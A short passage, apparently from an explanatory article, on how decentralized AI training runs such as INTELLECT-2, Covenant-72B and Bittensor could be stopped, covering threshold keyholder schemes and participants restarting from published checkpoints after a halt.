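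The runs in the table could have been halted at many points. Prime Intellect could have ended INTELLECT-2 by turning off its trainer. Covenant-72B had only about 24 active peers at a time, all using hardware that few people own, so a regulator might have been able to trace many of them. Pluralis has since moved its directory onto its own machines, which gives it more control over its runs than Long's proposal would allow.

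Organizers could also divide the power to stop a run among several people. If any five of nine keyholders can halt it, an attacker has to win over five, but five who refuse or can't be reached can block an emergency stop. If only two are needed, a stop is almost impossible to block but much easier to abuse. Dividing the keys also helps only if the keyholders are independent, and Dare said the three people who hold Bittensor's upgrade keys are not.

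Even a legitimate stop may not last if the code and the partly trained model are public. Participants who disagree can start a new run from the latest published version, much as Bittensor's contributors reportedly did after Covenant AI left.
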